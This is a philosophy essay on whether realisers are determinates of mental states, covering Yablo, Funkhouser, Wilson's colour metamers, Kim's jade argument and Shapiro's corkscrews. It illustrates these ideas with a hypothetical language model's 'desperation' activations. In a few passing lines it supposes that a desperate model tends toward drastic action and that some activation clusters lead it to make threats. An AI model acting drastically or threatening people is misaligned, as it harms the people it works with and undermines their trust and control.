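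The objection to Yablo works only if a single *exact* pain can have two realisers. Putnam needed only a weaker claim, which leaves open whether a human's pain always differs in some way from an octopus's, as scarlet differs from crimson. The stronger claim is plausible within one person, because it would be surprising if the pain always changed when one nerve cell fired instead of its neighbour. It is much harder to establish across species, because we have no good way to compare a human's pain with an octopus's that precisely.

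The claim is easier to defend for functional states. Two realisers with all the same causes and effects cannot differ with respect to a state that consists in having those causes and effects. In practice, two realisers will differ in some of their effects, such as the trace they leave on an electrode, so the objection depends on whether those effects are part of the state's functional role.

Critics have also appealed to the other marks of determination. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, describes the objection that a person could have two neural realisers of one mental state at once, whereas nothing can be two shades of red in the same place at once. This objection carries limited weight, since a sauce can have two tastes at once, sweet and sour. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) adds that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. To be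 plausible, this rule must make an exception for determinables in a single series, since scarlet is a determinate of both red and colour, and red is itself a determinate of colour.

A neural network can easily break this rule. Suppose a layer's activation vector realises desperation because of its projection onto one direction, and realises writing in French because of its projection onto another. Neither desperation nor writing in French is a form of the other. If the whole vector were a determinate of both, it would resemble "red and round". A defender of Yablo would do better to say that only part of the vector is a specific form of desperation, but would then have to explain which part.

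### States with nothing left to specify

The super-determinate argument starts from mental states that are already as specific as they can be. Ehring's example is a precise state of searing pain. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* describes a migraine that lasted several days. It would be odd to say that the migraine was pain only in a general way and needed further details to make it a particular pain. Yet it presumably had a neural realiser. If the realiser were a determinate of the migraine, it would have to be a more specific way of having that exact pain, and there seems to be no such thing.

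Funkhouser's model also rules out the possibility that the realiser is a specific form of pain in general without being a specific form of this exact pain. Call the exact pain M and its realiser P. If P were a determinate of pain, it would occupy a region of the space for pain. Because P guarantees M, that region could contain only M's point, and nothing in the space would distinguish P from M. But if M has other realisers, it can occur without P, so P and M are different properties. Whatever makes P more specific than M must therefore lie outside the space.

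The argument is most convincing for experiences. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* argues that an experienced shade of red seems complete, whereas we can always describe the surface of an apple in more detail by describing its smaller parts. Even the claim about experience is open to some doubt, since people might see colours only roughly at the edge of their vision. The paper replies that an experience may represent a colour vaguely without being indefinite itself.

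We cannot settle in this way whether a language model's desperation is super-determinate, because researchers define it by its causes and effects rather than by how it feels. We have to decide which causes and effects belong to its functional role. If the role includes only a tendency to take drastic action, a single number may specify it completely. If it includes the exact probability of every possible next word, (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) may be different states of desperation.

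### Worley's objection and the reply from powers

Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, argues against Yablo by appealing to the constituents of properties. Each determinate has all the constituents of its determinable and something extra. In the triangle example reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constituents of being a triangle include being a closed plane figure and having three sides, and being an equilateral triangle has the same constituents and one more. Worley argues that mental and physical properties do not meet the requirements for determination, whether we take mental states to be dispositions or take each mental event to be identical to a physical event.

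The difficulty is clearest for dispositions. If being in pain consists in being disposed to pull away and to guard an injury, then these dispositions are the constituents of pain. But a description of nerve fibres in terms of cells and electrical charges includes no disposition to guard an injury, so the constituents of pain do not seem to be among those of the nerve firing.

Shoemaker's account of powers offers a reply. In the earlier example, the human realiser P1 had powers A to F, and pain had only A, B and C. If a property's powers are its constituents, then P1 does contain all of pain's constituents, even if a description of its cells and charges doesn't mention them. As *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* explains, a mental property would then be like a part of each of its realisers.

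This is a good answer to Worley, but containing pain is not enough to make P1 a form of pain, since "red and round" contains red in the same way and is not a form of red. Worley's own account has trouble with such cases. Squares also have equal sides, so "equilateral triangle" looks like a conjunction of "triangle" and "equal-sided", and determinates are not supposed to be conjunctions of this kind. Funkhouser's model avoids the problem because it treats equality as a restriction on the three side lengths that every triangle has.

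The reply from powers shows that P1 has all the powers of pain, but it does not show that P1's other powers, D, E and F, are respects in which pains can differ, so it does not answer Funkhouser. This may not matter for the exclusion problem, because pain and P1 can share the power that produces a movement even if P1 is not a determinate of pain. Shoemaker came to regard determination as a special case of realisation, and someone who agrees can accept Funkhouser's conclusion without giving up mental causation.

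### How much of the analogy Yablo needs

Harbecke thinks that objections based on the marks of determination do not affect Yablo's theory, because the theory rests on the claim that the essence of a mental event is included in the essence of the physical event that realises it. In Harbecke's view, the traditional relation between red and scarlet only helped Yablo to find the theory.

Yablo's example of temperature supports this reading. Suppose some maximally specific property of a thing's molecules guarantees that its temperature is 95°C. According to Harbecke, Yablo treats this as a prototypical case of determination, although analysing the concepts would not reveal the connection. On Funkhouser's model, if degrees are the only dimension of temperature, 95°C is a single point, so this is not a case of determination.

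If Harbecke is right, Yablo can keep his account of mental causation. But "determination" then means something weaker than it did for Johnson, and we can no longer assume that different realisers of a state are different varieties of it. Someone who wants to learn about the varieties of desperation from activations relies on that assumption.

Aoyama shows how Yablo's view could fit into Funkhouser's model. Suppose that pain has a physical dimension whose only values are its three possible realisers, P1, P2 and P3. The range for pain is then {P1, P2, P3}, and the range for P1 is {P1}, a proper part of it. Pain and P1 also share fixed features such as being in space and time, so all three conditions hold and P1 determines pain. Aoyama acknowledges that assuming a physical dimension is controversial and that Funkhouser opposes Yablo's view.

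The construction also works in cases where it should not. We could give "yellow or angry" a dimension with two values, yellow and angry. The range for yellow would then be a proper part of the range for "yellow or angry", so yellow would count as a determinate of "yellow or angry", which is the result Searle rejected. The three conditions are useful only if we restrict what can be a dimension.

### The premise that the dimensions come first

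Funkhouser's case against Yablo depends on the premise that a state's dimensions are given independently of its realisers. On that premise, two different realisers can have the same values on all of the state's dimensions, and the state can be fully specific while much about its realiser remains open. Both claims are in doubt if facts about the realisers can add dimensions. Two brain states that seemed to realise exactly the same pain might then differ in a respect that counts as a difference in pain, and the migraine might not have been fully specific.

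The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts the premise. Funkhouser leaves it to science to decide what the dimensions of a kind are, and pain researchers are interested in mechanisms. The reviewer therefore asks why they could not treat different mechanisms as making different kinds of pain, as Funkhouser is willing to do for corkscrews. The reviewer suspects that Funkhouser excludes mechanisms in advance because he understands "pain-ness" purely in terms of how pain feels. Wilson also disputes the premise in her reply to the super-determinate argument, where she holds that a pain may be fully specific for psychology and still have a physical dimension.

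The premise is more plausible for functional states than for pain. When we say which causes and effects make up a state, we also say much about how its instances can differ, without mentioning what the state is made of. But that only helps if we can specify the role without first looking at the realisers. Researchers who study a network often start with a rough idea of "desperation" and revise it as they learn what the activations do.

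### Activations that explain a state without being forms of it

Suppose that desperation in the two-unit layer varies only in intensity, and that the projection measures this intensity. Desperation then has one dimension, whereas the space of activation vectors has two. Together with the weights, (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) each necessitate the same degree of desperation. Each vector can also help explain it, because a researcher can trace how the earlier layers produced the vector and how the later layers respond to it. But on Funkhouser's view neither vector is a specific form of desperation, because the vectors vary along a dimension that desperation lacks.

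Each vector is still a determinate of its projection, if we take the activations of the two units as the dimensions. The vectors with a projection of 2.6 form a straight line in the plane, and (3, 1) is one point on that line, so having the vector (3, 1) is a specific way of having a projection of 2.6. It does not follow that it is a specific way of being desperate. A network with no such layer might be equally desperate, in which case having this projection is only one way to realise the state.

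In the same example, whether a projection of 2.6 can be specified further depends on the choice of dimensions. If the dimensions are the activations of the two units, the projection is a line and can be specified further, but if the only dimension is the projection itself, it is a single point and cannot. The three conditions do not determine which description to use.

This affects what researchers can conclude from differences between activations. Suppose a researcher collects vectors from many episodes in which a model is desperate and finds that they form two clusters with the same range of projections. On Yablo's view, these could be two kinds of desperation even if the model behaves the same way in both. On Funkhouser's view, the clusters are so far only two kinds of realiser. To show two kinds of desperation, the researcher would need to find a difference in the causes or effects that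 make up the state, for example that one cluster leads to threats and the other to pleading.

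## The view that each science sets its own dimensions

Funkhouser's case against Yablo works only if the dimensions of pain are fixed before anyone looks at what realises it. In *Determination, realization and mental causation*, Jessica Wilson denies that they are, because she thinks a single property can have more dimensions in one science than in another. Psychologists could then correctly treat two brain states as the same pain while neuroscientists correctly treat them as two kinds of pain. Her evidence comes from colour science, where researchers study lights and surfaces that look exactly alike but differ physically.

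### Lights that look the same

Human colour vision starts with three types of receptor, called cones, which respond to broad, overlapping ranges of wavelengths. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, explain that all the information for seeing colour comes from these three responses. If the light from two objects produces the same three responses, the objects look the same colour, however different the two lights are. Such lights or surfaces are called metamers.

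A small model shows how this happens. It describes a light by its power in each of four bands that make up the visible spectrum. A real spectral power distribution does the same for a very large number of narrow bands. In the model, the first receptor adds up the power in bands 1 and 2, the second in bands 2 and 3, and the third in bands 3 and 4.

| Light | Power in bands 1 to 4 | Receptor responses |
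|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2, 3, 2) | (5, 5, 5) |
| B | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (5, 5, 5) |
| C | (5, 0, 5, 0) | (5, 5, 5) |
| D | (4, 2, 3, 2) | (6, 5, 5) |

A, B and C look the same, although C has no power in two of the bands. D differs from A by one unit in one band, which makes it physically much closer to A than C is, but D produces a different response and so can look different.

The difference between A and B is (1, −1, 1, −1). Each receptor adds two neighbouring bands, so a one-unit gain in one band cancels a one-unit loss in the other. We can therefore add any multiple of this difference to a light without changing the three responses, as long as no band ends up with negative power. No other direction has this property, because if band 1 goes up, band 2 must go down by the same amount to keep the first receptor steady, then band 3 must go up to keep the second steady, and band 4 must go down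 to keep the third steady.

The receptors map spectra to triples of responses, and the map is many-to-one. The spectra that give (5, 5, 5) are all those of the form (a, 5 − a, a, 5 − a), with a between 0 and 5. A direction along which the spectrum can change without changing the responses is a null direction of the map. Later stages of the visual system cannot distinguish spectra that differ only along a null direction, because they receive only the three responses. The number of independent null directions grows with the number of bands, and with thirty bands and three receptors there are at least 27.

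The two-unit layer from the earlier sections also has a null direction. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) differ by (2, −1.5), which is at right angles to the "desperate" direction. If the later layers respond only to the projection onto the "desperate" direction, the two vectors are metamers with respect to desperation. In a layer with thousands of units, a single projection leaves thousands of independent null directions.

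Whether two surfaces match also depends on the lighting. Suppose one surface reflects 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of the light in the four bands, and another reflects 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. Under a lamp with a power of 10 in every band, they send lights A and B to the eye, so they match. Under a lamp with a power of 20 in band 1 and 10 in the others, they send (6, 2, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 2, 3), which produce the responses (8, 5, 5) and (7, 5, 5), so they no longer match. Byrne and Hilbert therefore define a metameric pair of surfaces relative to a given illuminant. They add that such pairs are probably uncommon among natural objects, although modern colour technology produces many approximate ones.

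### Wilson's two morals

Wilson takes metamers to be different colours that have the same hue, saturation and brightness. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she draws two "metameric morals" from this: that a higher-level property such as colour may have physical determination dimensions, and that which dimensions a property has may depend on the science. In ordinary colour science, lights A and B have the same fully specified colour, but in the science of metamers they have different colours, distinguished by their spectra.

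Wilson does not fully settle which physical quantity to use. The obvious candidate is the spectrum of the light that reaches the retina. But she sees no barrier to including features outside the body, such as how a surface reflects light, if direct realism is true and we perceive objects themselves rather than inner images of them.

Suppose psychologists describe pains by intensity and quality, and a patient has a burning pain of intensity 7 on both Monday and Tuesday, but a different neural state realises it each day. Ehring and Walter would say that the two states do not differ mentally, so they cannot be determinates of the pain. Wilson can reply that the states differ along a dimension that neuroscientists add, though not along those that psychologists use. The same reply applies to the super-determinate argument, because a pain that psychologists cannot specify further may still be specifiable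 along a neural dimension. As Sam Coleman puts it in *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship*, Wilson is in effect replying that the argument begs the question by assuming that pain has no such dimension.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* fit this into Funkhouser's model. A point in one property space can, when "magnified", turn out to be a space with further dimensions. In the four-band model, the point (5, 5, 5) in the space of responses expands into the line of spectra from (0, 5, 0, 5) to (5, 0, 5, 0). Light A is one point on that line, so in the space of spectra, being light A determines having the colour (5, 5, 5), though it does not in the space of responses. The projection in 2.6 was likewise a line or a point, depending on the dimensions chosen.

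The drawback is that determination becomes relative to a science. Yablo asked whether a neural state is a specific form of pain and expected one answer. On Wilson's view, the answer may be yes in neuroscience and no in psychology. When she discusses how a cause can be relevant relative to one system of laws and not another, Wilson suggests that the relativity may reflect different, partly overlapping causal divisions in nature rather than just differences in vocabulary.

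The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neuroscience and psychopharmacology treat certain mental properties as sensitive to physical variation. If a drug stopped a patient's pain on Monday but had no effect on Tuesday, for example, a pharmacologist would have good reason to distinguish two kinds of pain. Funkhouser could accept this example, though, because the two pains differ in what stops them, and we might count that as part of what pain does. A clear case for Wilson would need two pains that differ only physically, and the pharmacologist would then have less reason to distinguish two kinds.

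### Are two metamers two colours?

Wilson credits one doubt about the example to Eric Funkhouser and Jill North. The word "colour" might name one type of property in the study of metamers and another in the rest of colour science, with neither being a more specific form of the other. The word "book" is ambiguous in a similar way, since a library with two copies of *Middlemarch* has one book in one sense and two in another. The copies may differ in their coffee stains, but that doesn't make coffee stains a dimension of novels. If "colour" is ambiguous like this, lights A and B differ in one property and match in another, and no single property has two sets of dimensions.

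In *Determination, realization and mental causation*, Wilson grants that this is possible but finds no motivation for it. She argues that treating metamers as specific kinds of colour gives a simpler and more unified account of what scientists do and how they talk. Part of her evidence for how they talk is Wikipedia's entry on colour, which described metamers as colours with the same appearance but different spectra, and so counted a pair of metamers as two colours.

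This is weak evidence, because scientists do not all talk this way. Byrne and Hilbert quote the colour scientist David MacAdam, who wrote that physicists use "color" for certain optical phenomena, while physiologists and psychologists use it for sensations. Byrne and Hilbert object to applying colour words to sensations, but they still distinguish physical colour from colour as we see it. The reading that Wilson calls unmotivated therefore has some motivation from outside the debate about pain.

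Byrne and Hilbert also classify metamers differently from Wilson. On their definition, a colour is determinate if normal observers in normal circumstances cannot discriminate by colour between objects that appear to have it. They identify each such colour with a type of reflectance, which is in effect a set of ways of reflecting light. Two metameric surfaces therefore have the same determinate colour despite their physical differences. Each surface has a more specific reflectance than the type requires, just as the vector (3, 1) is more specific than its projection requires, but the extra detail is not about colour.

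A type of reflectance can include reflectances that have little in common physically, so Byrne and Hilbert accept that physicists would find the types uninteresting. They don't think this makes the types any less real, since rubies would have reflected light as they do even if nobody had evolved to see them. Their view shows that one can treat colours as physical without treating every physical difference between metamers as a difference in colour.

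The role of dimensions in Funkhouser's theory gives another reason to side with Funkhouser and North. Coleman points out that dimensions can be treated as essential to a kind of property. On this view, colour is a different kind from smell because it has different dimensions, and anything with exactly the dimensions of colour would be colour. If that is right, a property with three dimensions and a property with four cannot both be colour. Wilson has to reject this principle if she wants one property to have both sets of dimensions.

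Giving it up is defensible, because researchers can revise a property's dimensions without changing the subject. For example, *Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* (2015) disputes the assumption that hue, saturation and lightness exhaust how the colours of surfaces look under varying illumination. If the criticism is correct, we have learned something about the same property, the appearance of colour. But Wilson needs two lists of dimensions that are both correct, whereas in this example one list replaces another because the first was incomplete.

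She may do better with powers than with dimensions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second moral then means that higher-level sciences associate fewer powers with determinables than lower-level sciences do. But neuroscientists can hardly add a power to pain itself. In the earlier example, the human realiser P1 had power D, the power to leave a certain trace on an electrode, and the octopus's realiser did not. If D belonged to pain, the octopus would not be in pain. It works better to say that pain has powers A, B and C in both sciences, and that neuroscientists also recognise powers such as D, which only some forms of pain have. Pain is then the same property in both sciences, which differ only in how finely they divide it. This reading still needs a reason to call P1 a form of pain rather than pain together with something else.

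### A colour together with its cause

Laurie Paul raised that problem for metamers. Even if a metamer is a specific kind of colour, it might be specific only in the way that "red and round" is more specific than "red". Being metamer A would then mean having an ordinary colour and having been caused by a certain spectrum on the retina. Determinates are not supposed to be conjunctions of this kind, so the example would no longer show that colours have a physical dimension.

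Wilson replies that we have no reason to think being caused by a certain retinal spectrum corresponds to a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in nature, as the chemical elements do. It is therefore not a scientific property, and Paul's conjunction lacks a second conjunct. This fits Wilson's clause about leftover powers, which rules out determination only if what is left over is a property in its own right.

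It fits less well with the first moral. Wilson wants the spectrum to matter enough to science to be a dimension of colour, but not enough for the corresponding causal property to be a scientific one. Yet a spectrometer can measure the power in each band whether or not anyone is looking, and a manufacturer who wants to know if two fabrics will still match in daylight has to know how they reflect each part of the spectrum. (Whether this makes the spectrum part of the laws about *colour* is a separate matter.)

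Wilson could distinguish the spectrum from the property of having been caused by it. Having a certain spectrum could be a respectable property of light even though having been caused by that light is not a respectable property of anything. Similarly, copper is a natural kind, but being three metres from some copper is not. But Wilson would then have to say which of the two properties is the dimension. If it is the spectrum, Paul can use the spectrum as the second conjunct. If it is the causal property, then by Wilson's own account a science has adopted a dimension that tracks no natural kind.

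A better defence is that a value on a dimension, such as a hue, need not be a property that something could have on its own. In the four-band model, a light's position along the null direction is the total power in bands 1 and 3 minus the total in bands 2 and 4, all divided by four. This number is 0.5 for light A and −0.5 for light B. Every light has such a number and a set of receptor responses that it would produce, just as every shade has a hue and a brightness. Roundness is different, since a perfectly clear lens is round without having any colour. So the number looks more like brightness than like roundness, and we need not treat it as a separate property added to the colour.

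This defence works if colours belong to lights or surfaces. If colours are appearances, then a light in a world without eyes would have the number but no colour, so the number would be a separate property. According to Coleman, Wilson does mean appearances: two experiences that nobody could tell apart can involve different "color appearance properties". That makes Paul's objection harder for her to answer.

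Wilson also says that we can treat metamers as determinates unless we have a reason to treat them as conjunctions. This may be enough for her immediate purpose of resisting arguments that realisation *cannot* be determination, but it gives us much less reason to believe that realisation *is* determination.

### Coleman's problem and the inverted view

Coleman's objection to Wilson starts from her comparison with colour. A brightness and a saturation need a hue to make a complete shade. Likewise, on Wilson's view, the way a pain feels needs a neural value to make a fully specific pain. But none of the dimensions of colour is more basic than the others, and they vary largely independently. If feeling and neural character are related like that, the neural dimension has no priority, and each dimension completes the other. Coleman calls the result something like "a dualism of dimensions or aspects".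 This is awkward for Wilson, whose account is meant to show how higher-level features could be nothing over and above physical ones.

The natural repair is to give the neural dimension priority and add that the same neural value always comes with the same feeling. Coleman replies that we would then have to explain why a particular neural value guarantees a particular feeling. This is the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. The problem has only moved from a relation between two properties to one between two dimensions of a single property.

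The four-band model shows why one physical dimension cannot easily meet all the requirements of the repair. The whole spectrum guarantees the three responses but is not independent of them in the way that hue is independent of brightness, while the number along the null direction is independent of the responses but guarantees nothing about them. This is harmless for colour matching, because we know the rule for getting from the spectrum to the responses. We have no such rule for getting from neural activity to the way pain feels. For a functional state in a network, the weights provide the rule, since they fix how the later layers respond to an activation vector. Coleman's complaint about the hard problem therefore applies to felt states but not to states defined by their causes and effects.

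Coleman also argues that Wilson's view makes some brain properties non-physical. Physical properties outside the head presumably have no felt dimension. If dimensions are essential to a kind of property, then brain properties with both a felt and a physical dimension differ in kind from those that make up the rest of the physical world. Wilson could avoid this by giving every physical property a felt dimension, but that would be a form of panpsychism, the view that mentality is present throughout nature. The argument depends on the same principle about dimensions that Wilson has reason to reject. It also concerns felt qualities in particular. Coleman allows that a physicalist might accept a higher-level property with a physical and a biological dimension, and a functional dimension looks no more troubling than a biological one.

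Coleman grants that Wilson could arguably avoid both problems by dropping the talk of dimensions and relying on her account of powers. But Coleman finds it unclear whether that account captures specification, since it requires only that the determinate have all the powers of the determinable and some more. The criticism is fair, and it applies to P1, whose extra powers might accompany the pain without specifying it.

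On Coleman's own inverted view, felt qualities are determinates of physical properties. This would explain why Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, can know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what it is like to see red, just as someone told only that a shape is a triangle cannot work out that it is isosceles. It would also explain why a blind scientist can learn the same physics of colour as a sighted one. A determinable can be understood through any of its determinates, so creatures with very different experiences can arrive at the same physical concepts.

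The inverted view loses some of the appeal of Yablo's. Coleman concedes that it plausibly cannot preserve the claim that pain is a more proportional cause of a wince than a neural state is. On one version, in which the felt value fixes the physical value, creatures with the same feeling must also be in the same physical state, so felt qualities are not multiply realisable. The view is also of little use for functional states. For it to apply to desperation, desperation would have to add some detail that a full description of the network's weights, activations and input leaves open, but such a description already settles what the network will do, apart from any random sampling.

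### Wilson's later work

Wilson (2024) still relies on determinables in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, where she writes that her case for the weak emergence of conscious mental states rests mainly on the claim that perceptions are determinable. In weak emergence, a higher-level feature depends on a lower-level one and has only some of the lower-level feature's powers. She also says that she largely leaves it to scientists to discover which features there are and which powers go with them, which fits her second moral.

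Wilson discusses an example from the philosopher Francesca Bellazzi that is closer to a functional state than colour is. Vitamin B12 has four chemically distinct forms, called vitamers, any of which can realise its biochemical functions. Biochemists characterise such a kind by both its structure and its function, so a single science uses both the vitamers' similarities and their differences. The example doesn't depend on how a vitamin looks or feels, which removes one source of dispute about metamers. But calling a molecule a form of B12 might mean only that it performs B12's functions. Funkhouser could describe the vitamers as four realisers of one function and deny that they are four specific ways of having that function.

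The B12 example also suggests how to decide which of a realiser's many powers belong to the higher-level feature. Wilson welcomes Bellazzi's proposal that evolution can settle this by indirectly selecting the chemical powers that bring about a certain effect in an organism. Training might do the same for a network, if it has selected for some effects of an activation pattern and not others. That would give us a reason, independent of what researchers find convenient to measure, for including a power in desperation.

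An earlier paper by Wilson, from 2010, suggests a different conclusion from the metameric morals. Its abstract on PhilArchive defines a degree of freedom as, roughly, an independent parameter needed to describe an entity's state so far as it matters to the entity's law-governed behaviour. In the four-band model, a spectrum has four degrees of freedom and a triple of responses has three. If higher-level states arise when some degrees of freedom drop out, it is natural to say that the fourth belongs to the light and not to its colour. On the metameric reply, the fourth does belong to colour in another science. The two ideas are compatible if a degree of freedom drops out only relative to a science, but then we need some account of when a science has identified the right degrees of freedom.

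### Metamers of desperation

The two clusters of activation vectors described earlier had the same range of projections and led to the same behaviour. On Wilson's view, they could be one state for someone who studies the model's behaviour and two forms of that state for someone who studies its activations.

For the second description to be right, there would have to be some reason to treat the difference between the clusters as a difference in desperation. Interpretability researchers' ability to measure the difference is not enough, because the colour of a flask is also measurable and is not a dimension of the gas's temperature. The example of metamers does not show what the reason could be.

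Steering can at least show researchers which kind of case they have. Adding (2, −1.5) to the vector (1, 2.5) turns it into (3, 1) without changing its projection. If changes like this don't affect the model's behaviour in any context the researchers try, the clusters resemble lights A and B. If they do affect it in some contexts, the clusters are more like two fabrics that match under shop lighting but differ in daylight, and even Funkhouser might count them as two kinds of desperation.

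## The view that states should be split to match their mechanisms

When two clusters of activation vectors lie behind one behaviour, "desperation" may be one word for two states, rather than the name of one state with two forms or two realisers. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim treat pain this way, which removes the obstacle that multiple realisation posed to identifying functional states with lower-level states. Lower-level variables then fix a functional state in the strongest possible way, because in a given kind of system the functional state is identical to a lower-level state.

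### From multiple realisation to an independent psychology

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument from multiple realisation to conclude that psychology is autonomous, meaning that its laws cannot be reduced to those of any physical science. Fodor accepted that every particular mental event is a physical event. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought reduction also required "bridge laws" that pair each psychological kind with a physical kind, so that the laws of psychology could be derived from those of physics. If pain has many realisers, the physical side of its bridge law is a long list joined by "or". Fodor thought such a list would almost certainly not be a kind in any physical science, because it would not figure in that science's laws.

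Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what we would lose without psychology. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. We can predict that the next key will be 1, because the pedestrian wants help and knows the emergency number. A description of nerves and muscles connects only one way of seeing a crash with one way of moving a finger. People who learned the number differently and have different brains will press the same key, so a physiologist who never mentions beliefs will miss the pattern.

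### Jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turned Fodor's reasoning against him. If pain occurs exactly when one of the physical states that realise it occurs, and the list of those states is too mixed to figure in laws, Kim asked why pain should be any better suited to laws than the list is.

Kim uses the example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green, but we then discover that every piece was jadeite. We have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. We would therefore stop regarding "jade is green" as well confirmed, even though every piece we examined fits it. Kim concludes that jade is not a kind that supports inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones.

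If we allowed such inferences for any list joined by "or", we could confirm almost anything. For instance, every black raven is an instance of "everything that is a raven or a swan is black". If black ravens confirmed that generalisation, they would also confirm that swans are black, even if nobody had observed a swan. Some lists joined by "or" do support these inferences. We can describe emeralds as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds", and evidence about one group is still evidence about the other, because we believe that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

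Kim thinks pain is like jade. Suppose studies of humans show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, the finding gives us little reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently. There would then be theories of human pain and of reptile pain, but no general theory of pain.

Fodor's defenders can answer that pain is a single higher-level property, the property of having some state with the right causes and effects. Kim replies that if only three states have the right causes and effects, then being in pain is just having the first, the second or the third. Wilson's argument about powers, described earlier, gives a reason to resist this identification. But Kim's point about evidence doesn't depend on that identification. We can learn little about Martians' anxiety from studying humans if different mechanisms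 underlie anxiety in the two species.

Kim proposes matching pain to a physical state within each type of structure, rather than across all systems: in systems of type T, pain occurs if and only if physical state P occurs. Lewis had earlier made a similar point with a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" are consistent if they are about different weeks. In the same way, pain can be one state in humans and another in molluscs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument for identity that Lewis and David Armstrong developed independently. We use "pain" for whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing. If science finds that in humans this state is the firing of certain fibres, then pain in humans is that firing.

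The definition of a functional state guarantees some of its causes and effects, whereas the meaning of "jade" does not guarantee a colour. If a tendency to take drastic action is part of what we mean by desperation, then every desperate model has it. Kim's argument applies to what we discover beyond the definition. For example, if desperation makes one model worse at arithmetic, we should not assume that it does so in a model with a different mechanism. This is good advice, but it does not rule out general laws. Finding the same effect across many different mechanisms would be evidence for one.

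Fodor answered in 1997 that geologists generalise successfully about mountains, although mountains are made of all sorts of stuff. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that mountains are all made of rock, and that informative generalisations usually concern narrower types such as volcanoes. The example therefore seems to support Kim's view more than Fodor's.

A more serious difficulty for Kim is that a single system may have several mechanisms for one state. Kim allows for this by letting P be a list joined by "or", but this is the kind of mixed list he objected to, now within one brain. He could split the state again, so that one person has two kinds of pain, but Ned Block objected that psychology would lose most of its generalisations if we split states this finely.

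### Matching the grain of the two descriptions

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suspect that multiple realisation looks common because philosophers describe minds roughly and brains precisely. Philosophers say that a human and an octopus share one state, hunger, despite large differences in what the animals seek and how they behave. Yet philosophers count much smaller differences between brains as enough for two brain states. If we described minds as precisely as brains, we would distinguish human hunger from octopus hunger, and each could have its own brain state. We might also find that the two animals share one kind of hunger and one kind of brain state if we described both minds and brains roughly.

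The same mistake is easy to make with networks, by comparing a one-word label for a state with the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. Almost every prompt produces a slightly different vector, so if each exact vector counts as a separate realiser, nearly every state that occurs twice is multiply realised.

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, support their diagnosis with brain mapping, in which neuroscientists compare species and use function to help draw the boundaries of brain areas. Much of what neuroscientists know about human vision began with studies of macaques. That would be surprising if the two species processed what they see in unrelated ways.

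Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, replies that common ancestry gives researchers a reason to look for such correspondences but does not guarantee them. In macaques, the visual area V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and V3A is not. In humans the reverse is true, even though researchers match these areas across the two species by how each maps the visual field. *Testing Multiple Realizability* objects that brain structures inherited from a common ancestor are the wrong evidence, and that researchers should look instead at similar traits that evolved separately. By the same reasoning, two models fine-tuned from one original may share a mechanism only because both inherited it, so models trained separately would be a better test.

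Bechtel and Mundale's warning about grain is useful, but we can't work out from it which grain to use. Figdor notes that multiple realisation and the identity theory both become trivial if we may pair any level of functional description with any level of physical description. We could always get a perfect match by splitting the function until it fitted the mechanisms.

### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro offered a way to decide which physical differences count as differences in realisation. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because both metals are rigid enough and the difference between them doesn't affect how the cork comes out. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are better candidates, because the first has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, whereas the second has two arms that raise the screw through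 gears when the user pushes them down.

Shapiro then posed a dilemma for anyone who claims to have found multiple realisation. If two realisers share all the properties that matter to the job, they are not different realisations. If they differ in those properties, they are different kinds of thing, and few laws will be true of both. All mousetraps can catch mice, and camera eyes and compound eyes both enable animals to see, but Shapiro calls such generalisations "numbingly dull".

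Different mechanisms can do the same job, so a difference in mechanism is not enough to show that a state should be split. How much the realisers have in common also depends on how demanding the job is. Things that remove corks have little else in common. But if two calculators have different circuits, someone who learns that one gives 391 for 17 × 23 can infer that the other does too, and can do the same for countless other calculations. A functional state with a rich set of causes and effects is more like calculating in this respect.

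Rosenberg (2001) also argues, in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, that Shapiro underestimates how often mechanisms will differ. Natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between structures with the same effects. Over time, organisms come to perform almost any function in several ways. Most genes are made of DNA, but retroviruses use RNA, and prions pass on their shape without either. The same reasoning applies to any training process that scores a network only on its outputs.

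Shapiro later developed a stricter test with Thomas Polger. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, two things are different realisations of one kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One science or model puts them in the same kind.
2. Another science or model puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
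4. The differences that the second science recognises are distinct from the individual differences that the first already recognises within the kind.

Corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, since colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths meet the third, because length affects leverage, but fail the fourth, because such small differences are only differences between individual corkscrews. The camera eye and the compound eye meet all four. Polger and Shapiro therefore accept that multiple realisation occurs, but think it is much rarer than Putnam and Fodor supposed.

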